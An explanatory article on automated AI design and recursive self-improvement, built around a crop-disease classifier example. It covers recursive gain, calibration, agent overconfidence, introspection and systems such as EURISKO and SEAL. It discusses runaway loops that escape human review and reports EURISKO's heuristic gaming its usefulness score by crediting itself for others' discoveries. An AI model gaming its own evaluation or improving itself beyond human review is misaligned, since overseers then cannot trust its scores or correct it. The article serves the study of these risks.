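# Automated AI design, self-improvement and the risk of runaway general intelligence

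## What is an automated AI designer, and what would a runaway be?

An automated AI designer is a system that takes a description of a task and produces an AI system to perform it, or improves an existing one, with little human work. Software has done parts of this job for decades, mostly trying hundreds of settings and keeping the best. Language models now also write training code, run experiments and, in some research systems, edit the software they run in. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. In the core of their sample, the number of papers rose from a handful per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

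The AI system that a designer builds is its product. Designer and product often have little in common. For example, a designer that fills a rack of servers might produce a spam filter. But a designer can also build its own next version, and a better designer may then produce an even better one. A runaway is self-improvement whose results speed up further improvement, and which happens too fast for people to direct.

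### The design loop

Suppose an agricultural service wants a program that names the disease on a cassava leaf from a photograph. Farmers will run it on cheap phones, often without a connection. That request is the task description, and a designer that receives it goes through six steps:

1. Specify. The designer turns the request into things it can measure: which diseases, how many megabytes, how many seconds per photograph, what error rate. It also picks the photographs that it will keep out of training and use only for testing.
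2. Propose. It chooses a candidate design, say a small image-recognition network and a recipe for training it.
3. Build. It writes the code and trains the network. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers inside it that determine how it turns a photograph into an answer.
4. Assess. An evaluator scores the candidate. Evaluators can be test suites, benchmarks, other models or people; in this case the evaluator is the set of test photographs plus a timer on a cheap phone.
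5. Accept. An acceptance test decides whether to keep the candidate. A sensible rule would be that it must fit on the phone and beat the best candidate so far by more than luck would explain.
6. Write back. The designer stores the accepted change in the place from which later work will start.

Then it proposes again, perhaps a few thousand times.

An automated designer can accept a change that doesn't improve the system. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes between generating, selecting and committing a candidate, and does not assume that accepted changes make a system more capable or safer. If the agricultural service took all its test photographs in bright sun, the designer could accept a classifier that fails on every cloudy day. Under Chen, Wang and Qu's definition of self-improvement, a version counts as better only according to some evaluator.

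### Three ways to build the classifier

The designer could tune a known method. It would take a small network someone else published, vary the image size, the number of layers and the training schedule, and deliver the best combination, without changing itself.

The designer could also invent a method. If no published network is both small enough and accurate enough, it might find a new way to compress a large network without losing the ability to recognize rare diseases. This is a much more impressive result, but if the designer saves only the finished classifier, the designer itself is again unchanged.

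Or the designer could rewrite itself to do better next time. Suppose its logs show that it used most of its computing budget on candidates that were clearly going to fail after ten minutes of training. It writes a routine that stops such runs early, tests it, and adds it to its own scaffold. The scaffold is the software around its language model: the prompts, tools, tests, memory and division of work. A month later, the revised designer takes on a request for a coffee-rust classifier.

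Systems of this last kind exist. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes recent coding agents that repeatedly read and modify their own source code, while the language model inside them stays fixed. Some keep an archive of earlier versions and can return to one to try different changes.

For the question of a runaway, the dull early-stopping routine matters more than the brilliant compression method, because it lands in the designer. (A designer could of course apply the compression method to its own language model, and then the invention would count as a change to itself too.)

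### From self-modification to recursive gain

Researchers use "self-improving" to mean several different things. Yampolskiy (2015) sorted such software into three levels in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. His shorter conference paper, *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, adds that each level is a subset of the one before.

The broadest level is self-modification, in which a program changes itself without necessarily improving. Yampolskiy's example is code that rewrites itself so that virus scanners or rival engineers cannot recognise it. Self-improvement is a narrower level within self-modification. For example, a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate solutions, can tune a program's settings to its surroundings. Returns diminish after the easy gains, and the underlying algorithm rarely becomes fundamentally more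 capable. The narrowest level is recursive self-improvement, in which the system also gets better at improving itself, so each new version should be better than the original at optimising the next. Yampolskiy knew of no working software of this kind in 2015.

He also excluded some things that look recursive. A system that buys more memory runs better, but it has not become better at improving itself. To do that, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. A program can also work on itself repeatedly and soon stop improving. If a compiler that optimises code for speed is run on its own source code, Yampolskiy supposes that the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain.

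Published definitions differ on whether the compiler is an example of recursive self-improvement. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised system for later work and later improvements, all of which the compiler does. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also requires that a kept modification change how the next improvement comes about. It counts systems only as precursors if their outer rules for proposing and judging changes stay largely fixed. Yampolskiy's standard is higher still, since he expects the improvements of a truly recursive system to grow.

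Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement in which the improved system makes the next improvement. Recursive gain is how much a system's ability to make improvements increases, as distinct from its scores on ordinary tasks. The compiler improves itself recursively, but its recursive gain soon falls to zero.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives recursive gain an exact form. Write *w*(*t*) for the least work that version *t* needs to produce a successor better than itself by a given amount. If version *t* helped to produce version *t* + 1, there is positive recursive gain when

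*w*(*t* + 1) < *w*(*t*)

for the same amount of improvement and the same outside information. Gain also counts as positive when the new version achieves a larger improvement, out of its predecessor's reach, for the same work. The important detail is that each version has to improve on itself. Reaching some fixed score can become easier while the next step up becomes harder.

For example, suppose the crop-disease designer needs 1,000 machine-hours to find a change to itself that cuts its classifiers' errors by a tenth. The revised designer then looks for a change that cuts them by a further tenth. There is recursive gain if it finds one in 800 hours, but not if it needs 1,300, even though its classifiers are then the best it has made.

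Few studies properly measure whether an AI system's improvement procedure has itself improved. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, of which 26 claimed a better improvement procedure. A swap test is the clean way to check such a claim. It gives the earlier and later procedures the same starting system and the same budget, then compares the successors they produce. Only 4 of the 26 studies made this comparison. A rising benchmark score in this literature is therefore usually evidence that the system improved, but weak evidence that the improvement procedure did.

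### Speed, generality and human direction

By definition, a runaway system doesn't have to be good at many things. The crop-disease designer might only ever make leaf classifiers for phones. If it revised itself weekly, each revision made the next one easier to find, and by autumn it was installing revisions faster than its owners could read them, it would be a runaway in speed, even though it was useless for anything but leaves. Its improvement would probably reach a limit, too. Yampolskiy points out that some problems, such as checkers, have a complete solution, after which no further improvement is possible, and a leaf classifier that makes no avoidable errors is in a similar position.

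The designer can also become more general at its engineers' pace, without a runaway. Its owners might extend it to X-rays, then to speech, then to warehouse schedules, with engineers spending six months on each extension. After enough years, it could come close to general AI, meaning AI that can learn and perform a wide range of tasks, including tasks its builders did not foresee.

Using one method on many problems is a weaker property than either of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on self-improving AI, made this point about neural networks in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He argued that they are generic because people can train them on any problem of a suitable shape, but that "genericity is not the same as generality". A designer that applies the same method to leaves and then to X-rays is generic in this sense.

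Fast progress does not prove a runaway either. Sunehag argues that progress can accelerate in calendar time because more people and machines join in and share their results, even while comparable improvements take more and more total work. He cites the code-hosting service GitHub, which reported 7.38 billion saved code changes in September 2026, more than five times the figure of a year earlier. Growth like that speeds up AI development even if no system has become better at improving systems.

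The "self" in self-improvement need not be a single program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that recursive improvement can run through a combination of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, so long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Yampolskiy similarly distinguished direct improvement, where the system is responsible for all its modifications, from indirect improvement, where people or other systems share the work. Control depends on who checks the changes. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish three kinds of loop: those in which a person reviews each change, those in which an automatic signal picks the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide on deployment, and closed loops with no human review. Nearly all the work they surveyed falls in the second group. A runaway requires a closed loop, or human review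 that has become a formality because the changes arrive too quickly.

The most serious scenario is an explosive transition to superhuman AI, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers most likely where systems improve themselves fully autonomously and across a wide range of capabilities.

### Where the worry comes from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough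 to tell us how to keep it under control". Yampolskiy's quotation of the passage leaves out this condition, and *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, restores it.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's argument to a 1959 version and notes that Alan Turing expected as early as 1951 that thinking machines would outstrip people and at some stage take control. Still, later philosophers start from Good. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats Good's 1965 passage as the basic statement of the argument.

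In September 1966, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one (reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*). The programs of his day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once that changed, he expected "a rapid evolutionary process", and he left open whether people could keep control of the machines. The idea later became known as "seed AI". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with defining it by recursive gain, meaning self-improvement that expands the capacity to improve as well as task performance.

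Good argues that a machine able to do everything can also design machines, while Minsky starts from a program that works on programs and asks what such a program must be able to do.

### The argument in four claims

The concern about automated AI designers follows Minsky's direction, and it comes down to four claims:

1. Automated AI design needs self-assessment (a system's measurement or prediction of its own performance, limits and errors) and self-improvement.
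2. These abilities are close to what general AI needs.
3. A system that has them could run away.
4. Narrow scope, meaning limits on a system's tasks, knowledge, actions, resources and self-modification, lowers that risk.

Each is easier to believe in a weak form than in the strong form the conclusion requires. A designer that tunes a published network has to assess its product, but it can produce a decent leaf classifier while knowing almost nothing about itself. Designers and general AI may share some requirements without being close, much as cars and aeroplanes both need engines. The compiler that optimises itself has a modest ability to self-improve, but it stops improving after a few passes.

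The claims are also in tension. If good AI design takes nearly general abilities, then a designer that builds only narrow products need not be narrow itself. The agricultural service would receive a small classifier that handles only cassava leaves. The system that built it might write software, run experiments and revise its own code, and limiting the classifier would not limit that system.

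## What must the designer know about itself and its products?

Self-assessment ranges in difficulty from counting a classifier's mistakes to describing one's own reasoning. The easier kinds are enough for a designer that only tunes published networks, but one that rewrites itself also needs to know why its projects fail and how likely the next one is to succeed. Language models have done badly at both in tests.

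### Testing the product on new photographs

Testing a classifier on photographs kept out of its training is easy to do badly. In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) built a leaf-disease classifier almost exactly like the one the agricultural service asked for. It takes up 2.26 megabytes and needs about 4 milliseconds per photograph on an ordinary processor. They trained it on PlantVillage, a public collection that mostly shows leaves on clean backgrounds under controlled conditions. It correctly classified 98.88% of 8,146 held-out PlantVillage photographs, but only 13.10% of 252 photographs from PlantDoc, a collection from natural surroundings. When they mapped which parts of a photograph drove the answers, they found that classifiers trained on PlantVillage relied mostly on the background, even when the diagnosis was correct.

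Photographs set aside for testing are sometimes hardly new to the model. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) reports a leaf classifier that got 771 of 772 photographs right, but cautions that the score is probably too high because PlantVillage contains several pictures of the same leaf, so a random split can put near-copies in both the training set and the test set. The researchers also used the same 772 photographs to decide when to stop training.

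Better training photographs solve part of the problem. *AgriPath* (2026) measures classifiers by F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false diagnoses. Networks trained only on laboratory photographs scored above 96 in the laboratory and below 7 in the field. Adding field photographs to the training set raised the field score to between 70 and 75. But a classifier with a good average score in the field can still do badly on hard cases. In *Assessing a mobile-based deep learning model for plant disease surveillance* (2018), a phone classifier for cassava was right on 80.6% of field photographs of leaves with pronounced symptoms, but only 43.2% of those with mild symptoms.

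The designer therefore has to know where its test photographs came from, how they differ from the ones farmers will take, and which of them it has already used to make decisions. It needs this knowledge, none of which is about itself, whether it tunes a known method, invents a new one or rewrites itself.

### Knowing how confident to be

Suppose the service wants the program to display "ask an agronomist" whenever the classifier's confidence is low. That confidence then has to reflect how likely the answer is to be right. A classifier is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right.

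The usual measure is expected calibration error. Sort the *N* answers into bins by confidence. For each bin *m*, which holds *n*ₘ answers, take the gap between the share that were right, acc(*m*), and the average confidence, conf(*m*). Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |acc(*m*) − conf(*m*)|

Say the classifier diagnoses 1,000 leaves. On 600 of them its confidence is 95%, and it gets 540 right, or 90%. On the other 400 its confidence is 70%, and it gets 200 right, or 50%. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, so its confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average.

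*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks can become worse calibrated even while they make fewer mistakes. It also found that the best remedy is often temperature scaling, a very simple method that divides the network's raw scores by a single number, which the designer picks using held-out data. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, this leaves accuracy unchanged, because the same disease still gets the highest score. A number that suits laboratory photographs may be wrong for photographs taken in a field.

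Besides calibration, the designer needs discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The classifier above gets 74% of its answers right overall, so if it gave 74% confidence to every leaf, its calibration error would be zero, but the farmer wouldn't know which diagnoses to doubt. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer got higher confidence than every wrong one.

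### Noticing that something has gone wrong

No test set covers everything that farmers will photograph, so someone has to watch the classifier after its release. Software engineers have a standard recipe for this. In the early 2000s IBM launched a programme called autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that runs the body without conscious effort. Kephart and Chess, of IBM, described computing systems that would manage themselves according to an administrator's goals. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) sets out the loop that such systems commonly use, in which a managing system looks after a managed one. With the designer managing its leaf classifier, the loop might run like this:

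- Monitor: phones report how often the classifier's confidence falls below 60%, and agronomists check 200 diagnoses a week.
- Analyse: in the first week of the rains, the share of low-confidence photographs rises from 5% to 30%, and the agronomists find twice as many errors as usual.
- Plan: the designer decides to collect 500 photographs under cloud and retrain, because a brightness filter would cost less but fix fewer errors.
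- Execute: it retrains the classifier, tests it and sends it to the phones.

The four steps share a store of knowledge, such as last year's error rates. The agronomists matter in this example because a classifier that relies on the background can be confidently wrong, and its confidence would then not reveal the error.

Language models now perform some of these steps. *Autonomic Microservice Management via Agentic AI and MAPE-K Integration* (2025) criticises an earlier attempt for merging analysis with planning, which makes it harder to distinguish what the system found from what it decided to do about it. That attempt also let the software act without human oversight.

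In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), Anderson and Perlis wanted systems to apply this sort of monitoring to their own decision-making. Their "metacognitive loop" has three steps: note that something is wrong, assess it, and guide a response into place. They cite a driverless vehicle in a desert race that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. If the vehicle had had an expectation of moving forward, it could at least have registered that it wasn't doing so. They also describe a satellite that turned away from Earth on command and could never receive another command, because nobody had told it to turn back.

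Anderson and Perlis argue that a system benefits from noticing a problem even when it can't work out the cause, because it can still ask for help, try something else or give up. The self-rewriting designer might expect a week of machine time to yield at least one change worth keeping. If three weeks pass without one, it should stop and alert an engineer.

Basic checks for whether an agent is stuck are easy to build. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes an agent (a language model that acts through tools) that operates Android phones. Its prompt tells it to review its history and to change strategy after repeated failures. Ordinary code also checks for repeated actions and for actions that leave the screen unchanged. When the code first detects either problem, it adds a warning to the model's input. If it detects a problem again before the agent has reached a new screen,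 it marks the current subgoal as failed and forces a new plan.

### Finding the cause

An alarm can signal a failure without identifying its cause. The classifier might fail in the rain because most of the training photographs were taken in sunny weather or because the designer compressed the network too much, and these problems need different fixes. A designer that invents methods needs to diagnose why its products fail, since otherwise it can only invent at random, and one that rewrites itself needs to do the same for its own parts.

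Designers often consist of several agents, such as one that collects photographs and another that writes the training code. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the step at which such a system failed as the earliest step after which it could no longer succeed. Suppose one agent deletes the only photographs of a rare disease at step 12, and the classifier fails its test at step 40. The failure step is 12, unless there was a backup from which another agent could still have restored the photographs.

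Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 systems of this kind and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The best of three automated methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. The methods used models from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Still, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which examines research agents on 100 tasks, attributes most of their failures to one root weakness. The agents can carry out each step of a project, but they don't check whether the results hold up or re-plan when they fail to.

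A system can diagnose a fault by experimenting as well as by reading logs. Robots have done this for twenty years using a self-model, an internal description of a system's own parts and abilities that it uses to predict what it can do. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) describes a four-legged, starfish-like robot that Bongard and colleagues built in 2006. When its movements stopped matching its self-model, the robot tried various actions, measured the results, and kept the versions of the model that best predicted them. It then used the updated model to learn a new walk, which let it recover from the loss of a leg. A robot in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) also identifies the type of damage before it updates its model. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), researchers bent a robot arm and retrained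 its self-model on new data, after which it could again predict its own shape accurately.

The self-rewriting designer could do something similar. Its self-model might include the prediction that its data-cleaning tool discards about 5% of photographs. If a project fails and the tool turns out to have discarded 40%, the designer can suspect the tool and rerun the project with the older one to check. Self-modelling is somewhat harder for software, because a scaffold may contain hundreds of files that interact, whereas a robot arm has a handful of joints and a camera can check its shape. Self-models also appear on lists of requirements for general AI, but using one in this way doesn't require the designer to be self-aware in any deep sense.

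### Predicting its own success

The designer should estimate whether it will succeed before it accepts the coffee-rust project or commits a month of computing to rewriting its own search routine. Two recent studies tested whether language models can predict their own success on programming tasks.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems before they tried. Every model was overconfident. Most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models. In a further test on 499 longer software repairs, the researchers asked for a new estimate after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although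 the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder repairs in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One copy of a model attempted each repair, and other copies estimated its chance of success, either before the work started or after reading the finished repair.

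| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after reading the repair | AUROC before the work | AUROC after reading the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates sorted successes from failures slightly better when the models made them before seeing a repair than after. With 100 tasks the differences could be chance, but all three models show the same pattern, and Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking repair inflates the estimates. In one case the early estimate was 45%, because the model couldn't check the exact name of a setting in the Chromium browser engine. The estimate rose to 82% after the model read a tidy repair, but the repair failed.

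Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction just lowered every estimate by about the same amount, and a statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the error much further, to 0.01.

Developers can easily correct overconfidence this regular from outside the designer, by recording its past estimates and outcomes and adjusting new estimates to match. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates must mostly sit near the average success rate of 35%. The designer could then estimate how often it fails, but could barely predict which attempts will fail. To predict that, it needs better information or better training. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tries better training. It trains an agent's confidence at each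 step on whether the whole task eventually succeeds, and reports that a weak agent's confidence can become a reliable early signal. Reinforcement learning already runs many attempts at each task, so it already produces the outcomes needed for this training.

### Deciding whether to keep searching

The designer could always try one more network. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out in 1991 when a reasoner should stop, and their answer applies to any search that costs something. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition: the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the eventual decision, minus the cost of computing. When no available computation has a positive value, stop and act on the best option so far. If the designer looks only one step ahead, the value of a computation *c* is

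VOC(*c*) = E[value of the best choice after *c*] − value of the best choice now − cost(*c*)

where E stands for the expected value. Suppose a training run costs $30 and has a 4% chance of producing a classifier worth $1,000 more to the service than the current best. Its value is $40 − $30 = $10, so the designer should start it. Ten minutes in, the run looks poor, and the chance has dropped to 1%. Finishing would cost another $28 for an expected gain of $10, so the designer should abandon it. The early-stopping routine that the self-rewriting designer added to its scaffold is a crude version of this calculation.

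*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, so practical systems tend to look one step ahead. A designer that does this will miss a new compression method that pays off only after a second round of training, because each step looks worthless on its own. This is tolerable for a designer that only tunes known methods, but a serious handicap for one that invents new ones.

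Researchers still apply this idea to current agents. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) uses the same weighing of benefits and drawbacks to examine when more reasoning, evidence or checking is worth the delay for an agent that operates graphical interfaces.

The calculation depends on the probabilities that go into it. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine programming contracts in a row. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model had an even chance of being able to do the job. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would make 50 cents per contract offered. All the models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts they couldn't complete. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious after its losses and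 was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer. This raised its profits, although it got no better at telling which contracts it could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and roughly broke even.

### Looking inside

So far the designer has learned about itself as an outsider could, from logs, test scores and past estimates. Language models can also answer questions about their own internal states. If those answers were reliable, a designer might learn directly that its model relies on a bad assumption, before any test fails.

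It is hard to tell whether a model is introspecting or just guessing well. A model can correctly say that it is a language model because its training data contained that statement. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore sets four conditions for counting a model's report about itself as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own earlier output. It must also have registered the state internally before describing it, which Lindsey could test only indirectly.

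In his main experiment, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity on text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on a control text, and added the difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. In his best-known example, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting, before its own words could have revealed the injection. At the best injection strength and location, Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time. They also added details that Lindsey thinks they may have made up, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

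Other evidence is mixed on whether models have privileged access to themselves, meaning information that an outside observer lacks. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues, in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts how one team found that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, from a sentence it had just written. But Song and colleagues then found that models judged other models' temperatures equally well, so they were probably reading clues in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

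Introspection that misses four events out of five in ideal conditions is not much use for engineering. The designer doesn't need it, because it can run itself on a hundred old projects and count the failures. This is slower than introspection but much easier to trust.

### Who should manage the learning?

In most self-improving systems, people decide what the system practises, how it learns and what counts as progress. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that this will eventually limit these systems. They want the agent itself to know its abilities and the available ways to learn, to plan what and how to learn, and to evaluate whether the plan worked. They call the process intrinsic when the agent makes these decisions and extrinsic when a fixed procedure written by people does.

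They expect fixed procedures to fail when the subject changes or the agent's ability grows. A procedure that learns from leaf photographs with known diagnoses cannot learn to advise farmers on planting dates if no one can yet tell which advice was right. As an agent's ability grows, it can become better at producing solutions than at judging them, and a loop that depends on its judgement then stops helping.

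Liu and van der Schaar find from case studies that few systems, if any, revise how they learn. STaR, a 2022 method, has a model attempt problems and trains it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The model has no control over this procedure. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and picks its own next task, and it outperformed versions that followed an expert's curriculum. But it always learns in the same way, by writing new skills as short programs.

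The word "require" in Liu and van der Schaar's title is too strong for this evidence, and they accept that systematic comparisons are still missing. STaR and Voyager differ in much more than who makes the decisions. An alternative that needs very little self-knowledge is to produce many variants of the designer, test them all, and keep the best. Liu and van der Schaar suggest this kind of selection as a way to develop metacognitive skills. Metacognition should make improvement more efficient, possibly much more, because a designer that understood its failures should need fewer trials. This matters when each trial takes a month of computing, but it doesn't make metacognition a requirement.

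Testing a system that keeps learning is also harder than testing a leaf classifier. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues argue that a score at one moment misses important things about such a system, including how fast it learns, what it retains and how well old knowledge helps with new tasks. The self-rewriting designer would have to track all of this about itself, and each rewrite would make its earlier measurements a little more out of date.

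Since the position paper appeared, researchers have built agents that do more of this work. *SelfSearch* (2026) gives an agent an editable copy of its own code and records of its earlier attempts to improve itself, including code changes and check results. The agent uses these records to revise itself, without any scores on outside tasks. Some revisions add reusable tools or fix faults in how it uses existing ones. *Hyperagents* (2026) combines self-editing with selection from an archive of versions. Without being told to monitor themselves, these agents wrote code to measure their own performance, diagnose their faulty behaviour and pass on knowledge to later versions. This finding comes from reading the agents' code changes, which can't show how much the monitoring code contributed to their progress or whether its measurements were right.

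Liu and van der Schaar warn that an agent managing its own learning without outside guidance could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want. In one arrangement they propose, people set the goals and limits, and the agent manages its learning within them. The agricultural service might fix the list of diseases, the computing budget and the final field test, and let the designer decide which experiments to run.

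## What must the designer be able to change in itself?

A designer that tunes published networks could meet the agricultural service's needs for years without changing itself. Suppose it chooses among four network depths, five image sizes and six training schedules, which gives 120 possible designs. One of them will probably work well enough for coffee rust. Then the service asks for a program that warns farmers of potato blight from weekly rainfall and temperature readings. All 120 designs are image classifiers, so none of them can use a table of weather data. The designer needs a new building block, such as a network layer that processes sequences.

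Sometimes the building blocks are fine but the search rule is the problem. If a training run takes one minute, the designer can try all 120 designs in two hours. If it takes a week, trying them one by one would take more than two years, so the designer needs a better way to choose which ones to try.

An engineer could make either change. The designer has to make them itself only if its owners want it to take on new kinds of task, or keep improving, without waiting for engineers.

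### Three levels of self-programming

*Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) sorts self-programming systems by how deep their changes go. In this account, a system has a finite set of actions it can execute, and self-programming combines these actions into a program that should reach a given goal. People supply the principles for doing this in advance, and the system works out the details from its own experience.

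1. At level one, the system composes programs from the actions it already has. The designer might use its existing tools in a new order, cropping each photograph before sorting it instead of afterwards.
2. At level two, it can also create new actions. The designer might write the sequence-reading layer for the blight task, and from then on use it like any other part.
3. At level three, it can also change the principles by which it composes programs and creates actions. The designer might replace "try every design" with a rule that uses short, cheap runs to predict which designs deserve a full one.

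Thórisson and colleagues define actions relative to a particular level of software, because an action that is new at one level may not be new at another. The processor, for example, runs the sequence-reading layer using the same basic instructions as before. A designer that writes Python can in principle create any action it needs, because Python can express any computation. But it still has to find the right one, and its owners may not let it edit every part of its own software.

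Each further level of self-modification makes a system more flexible, but also less stable and harder to analyse. Thórisson and colleagues add that the ability to self-program is no advantage by itself. Without good principles to guide it, such a system is worse than an ordinary program because it has more ways to go wrong. Some program must also always control the changes, so self-modification has to stop at some level.

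### EURISKO

EURISKO, an early program, already reached into the third level. Douglas Lenat built it in 1981 to solve problems with heuristics, or rules of thumb. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a popular Chinese history of self-improving AI, EURISKO also generated, revised and scored its own heuristics, and applied this process to itself.

EURISKO's great success was at Traveller TCS, a game of space battles with a national championship. It designed fleets, simulated battles and adjusted its strategy after defeats. It won the championship in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules.

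EURISKO was less successful at scoring its heuristics. One heuristic discovered nothing, but it added its own name to the credits whenever another heuristic made a discovery, so its usefulness rating rose almost to the maximum. Huxiu argues that EURISKO got stuck at the same point as other early systems because it could rewrite its heuristics, but people had fixed the measure of improvement in advance. The ability to rewrite its own rules for making rules was therefore not enough to produce a runaway.

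### Memory and prompts

Current systems differ mainly in which part of themselves they change, which depends partly on what their owners make accessible. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), several improvement methods could edit the source code of one coding agent, MiniSWE, but only the prompts, skills, settings and surrounding software of another, OpenAI's Codex.

The shallowest change adds to the text that the language model reads. Reflexion, a 2023 method that Huxiu describes, has a model write a short review whenever it fails a task. It stores the review in a memory file and adds it to the model's input the next time a similar task comes up. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, Reflexion got 91% right, against 80% for GPT-4, the best earlier result. The model's weights stay the same, so deleting the file removes the improvement.

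An agent can also ruin its own notes by editing them. The pseudonymous Chinese essayist Capybara in Silicon Valley (2026) describes two ways this happens in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"). Prompts tend to get shorter and vaguer each time a model optimises them, until the useful details are gone. And if a model rewrites a whole manual every round, it gradually loses what it learned in earlier rounds. The ACE method avoids this by only adding entries or editing single ones. One part of ACE performs tasks, another analyses the successes and failures, and a third merges the lessons into the manual. ACE improved results by 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones.

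Notes like these would help the crop-disease designer a lot with facts such as "phones in the northern district record the wrong date", but less if its language model couldn't understand a weather series.

### Training data and weights

Changing the weights alters how the model responds even without any notes. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduces SEAL, in which a language model writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model writes a "self-edit", which specifies training examples based on the passage and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. The system trains the model on these examples, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing it the passage. An outer loop of reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kinds of self-edit that led to good test results.

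With this training, accuracy on the questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. The model's own study material also worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model.

SEAL produces a narrow kind of recursive gain, since the model learns to write more useful study material for its own training. The model controls little of the process, though. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the scaffold, but SEAL limits it to training data and settings. A fixed procedure then applies these to the weights. The reinforcement learning that taught the model to write better self-edits also does not change, so the model gets no better at running that part.

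The method takes a lot of compute because the system has to train and test the model to score each self-edit. Repeated updates can also erase older abilities. Capybara in Silicon Valley reports that SEAL's developers therefore recommend keeping facts in an external memory and changing the weights only for lessons that should permanently affect the model's behaviour.

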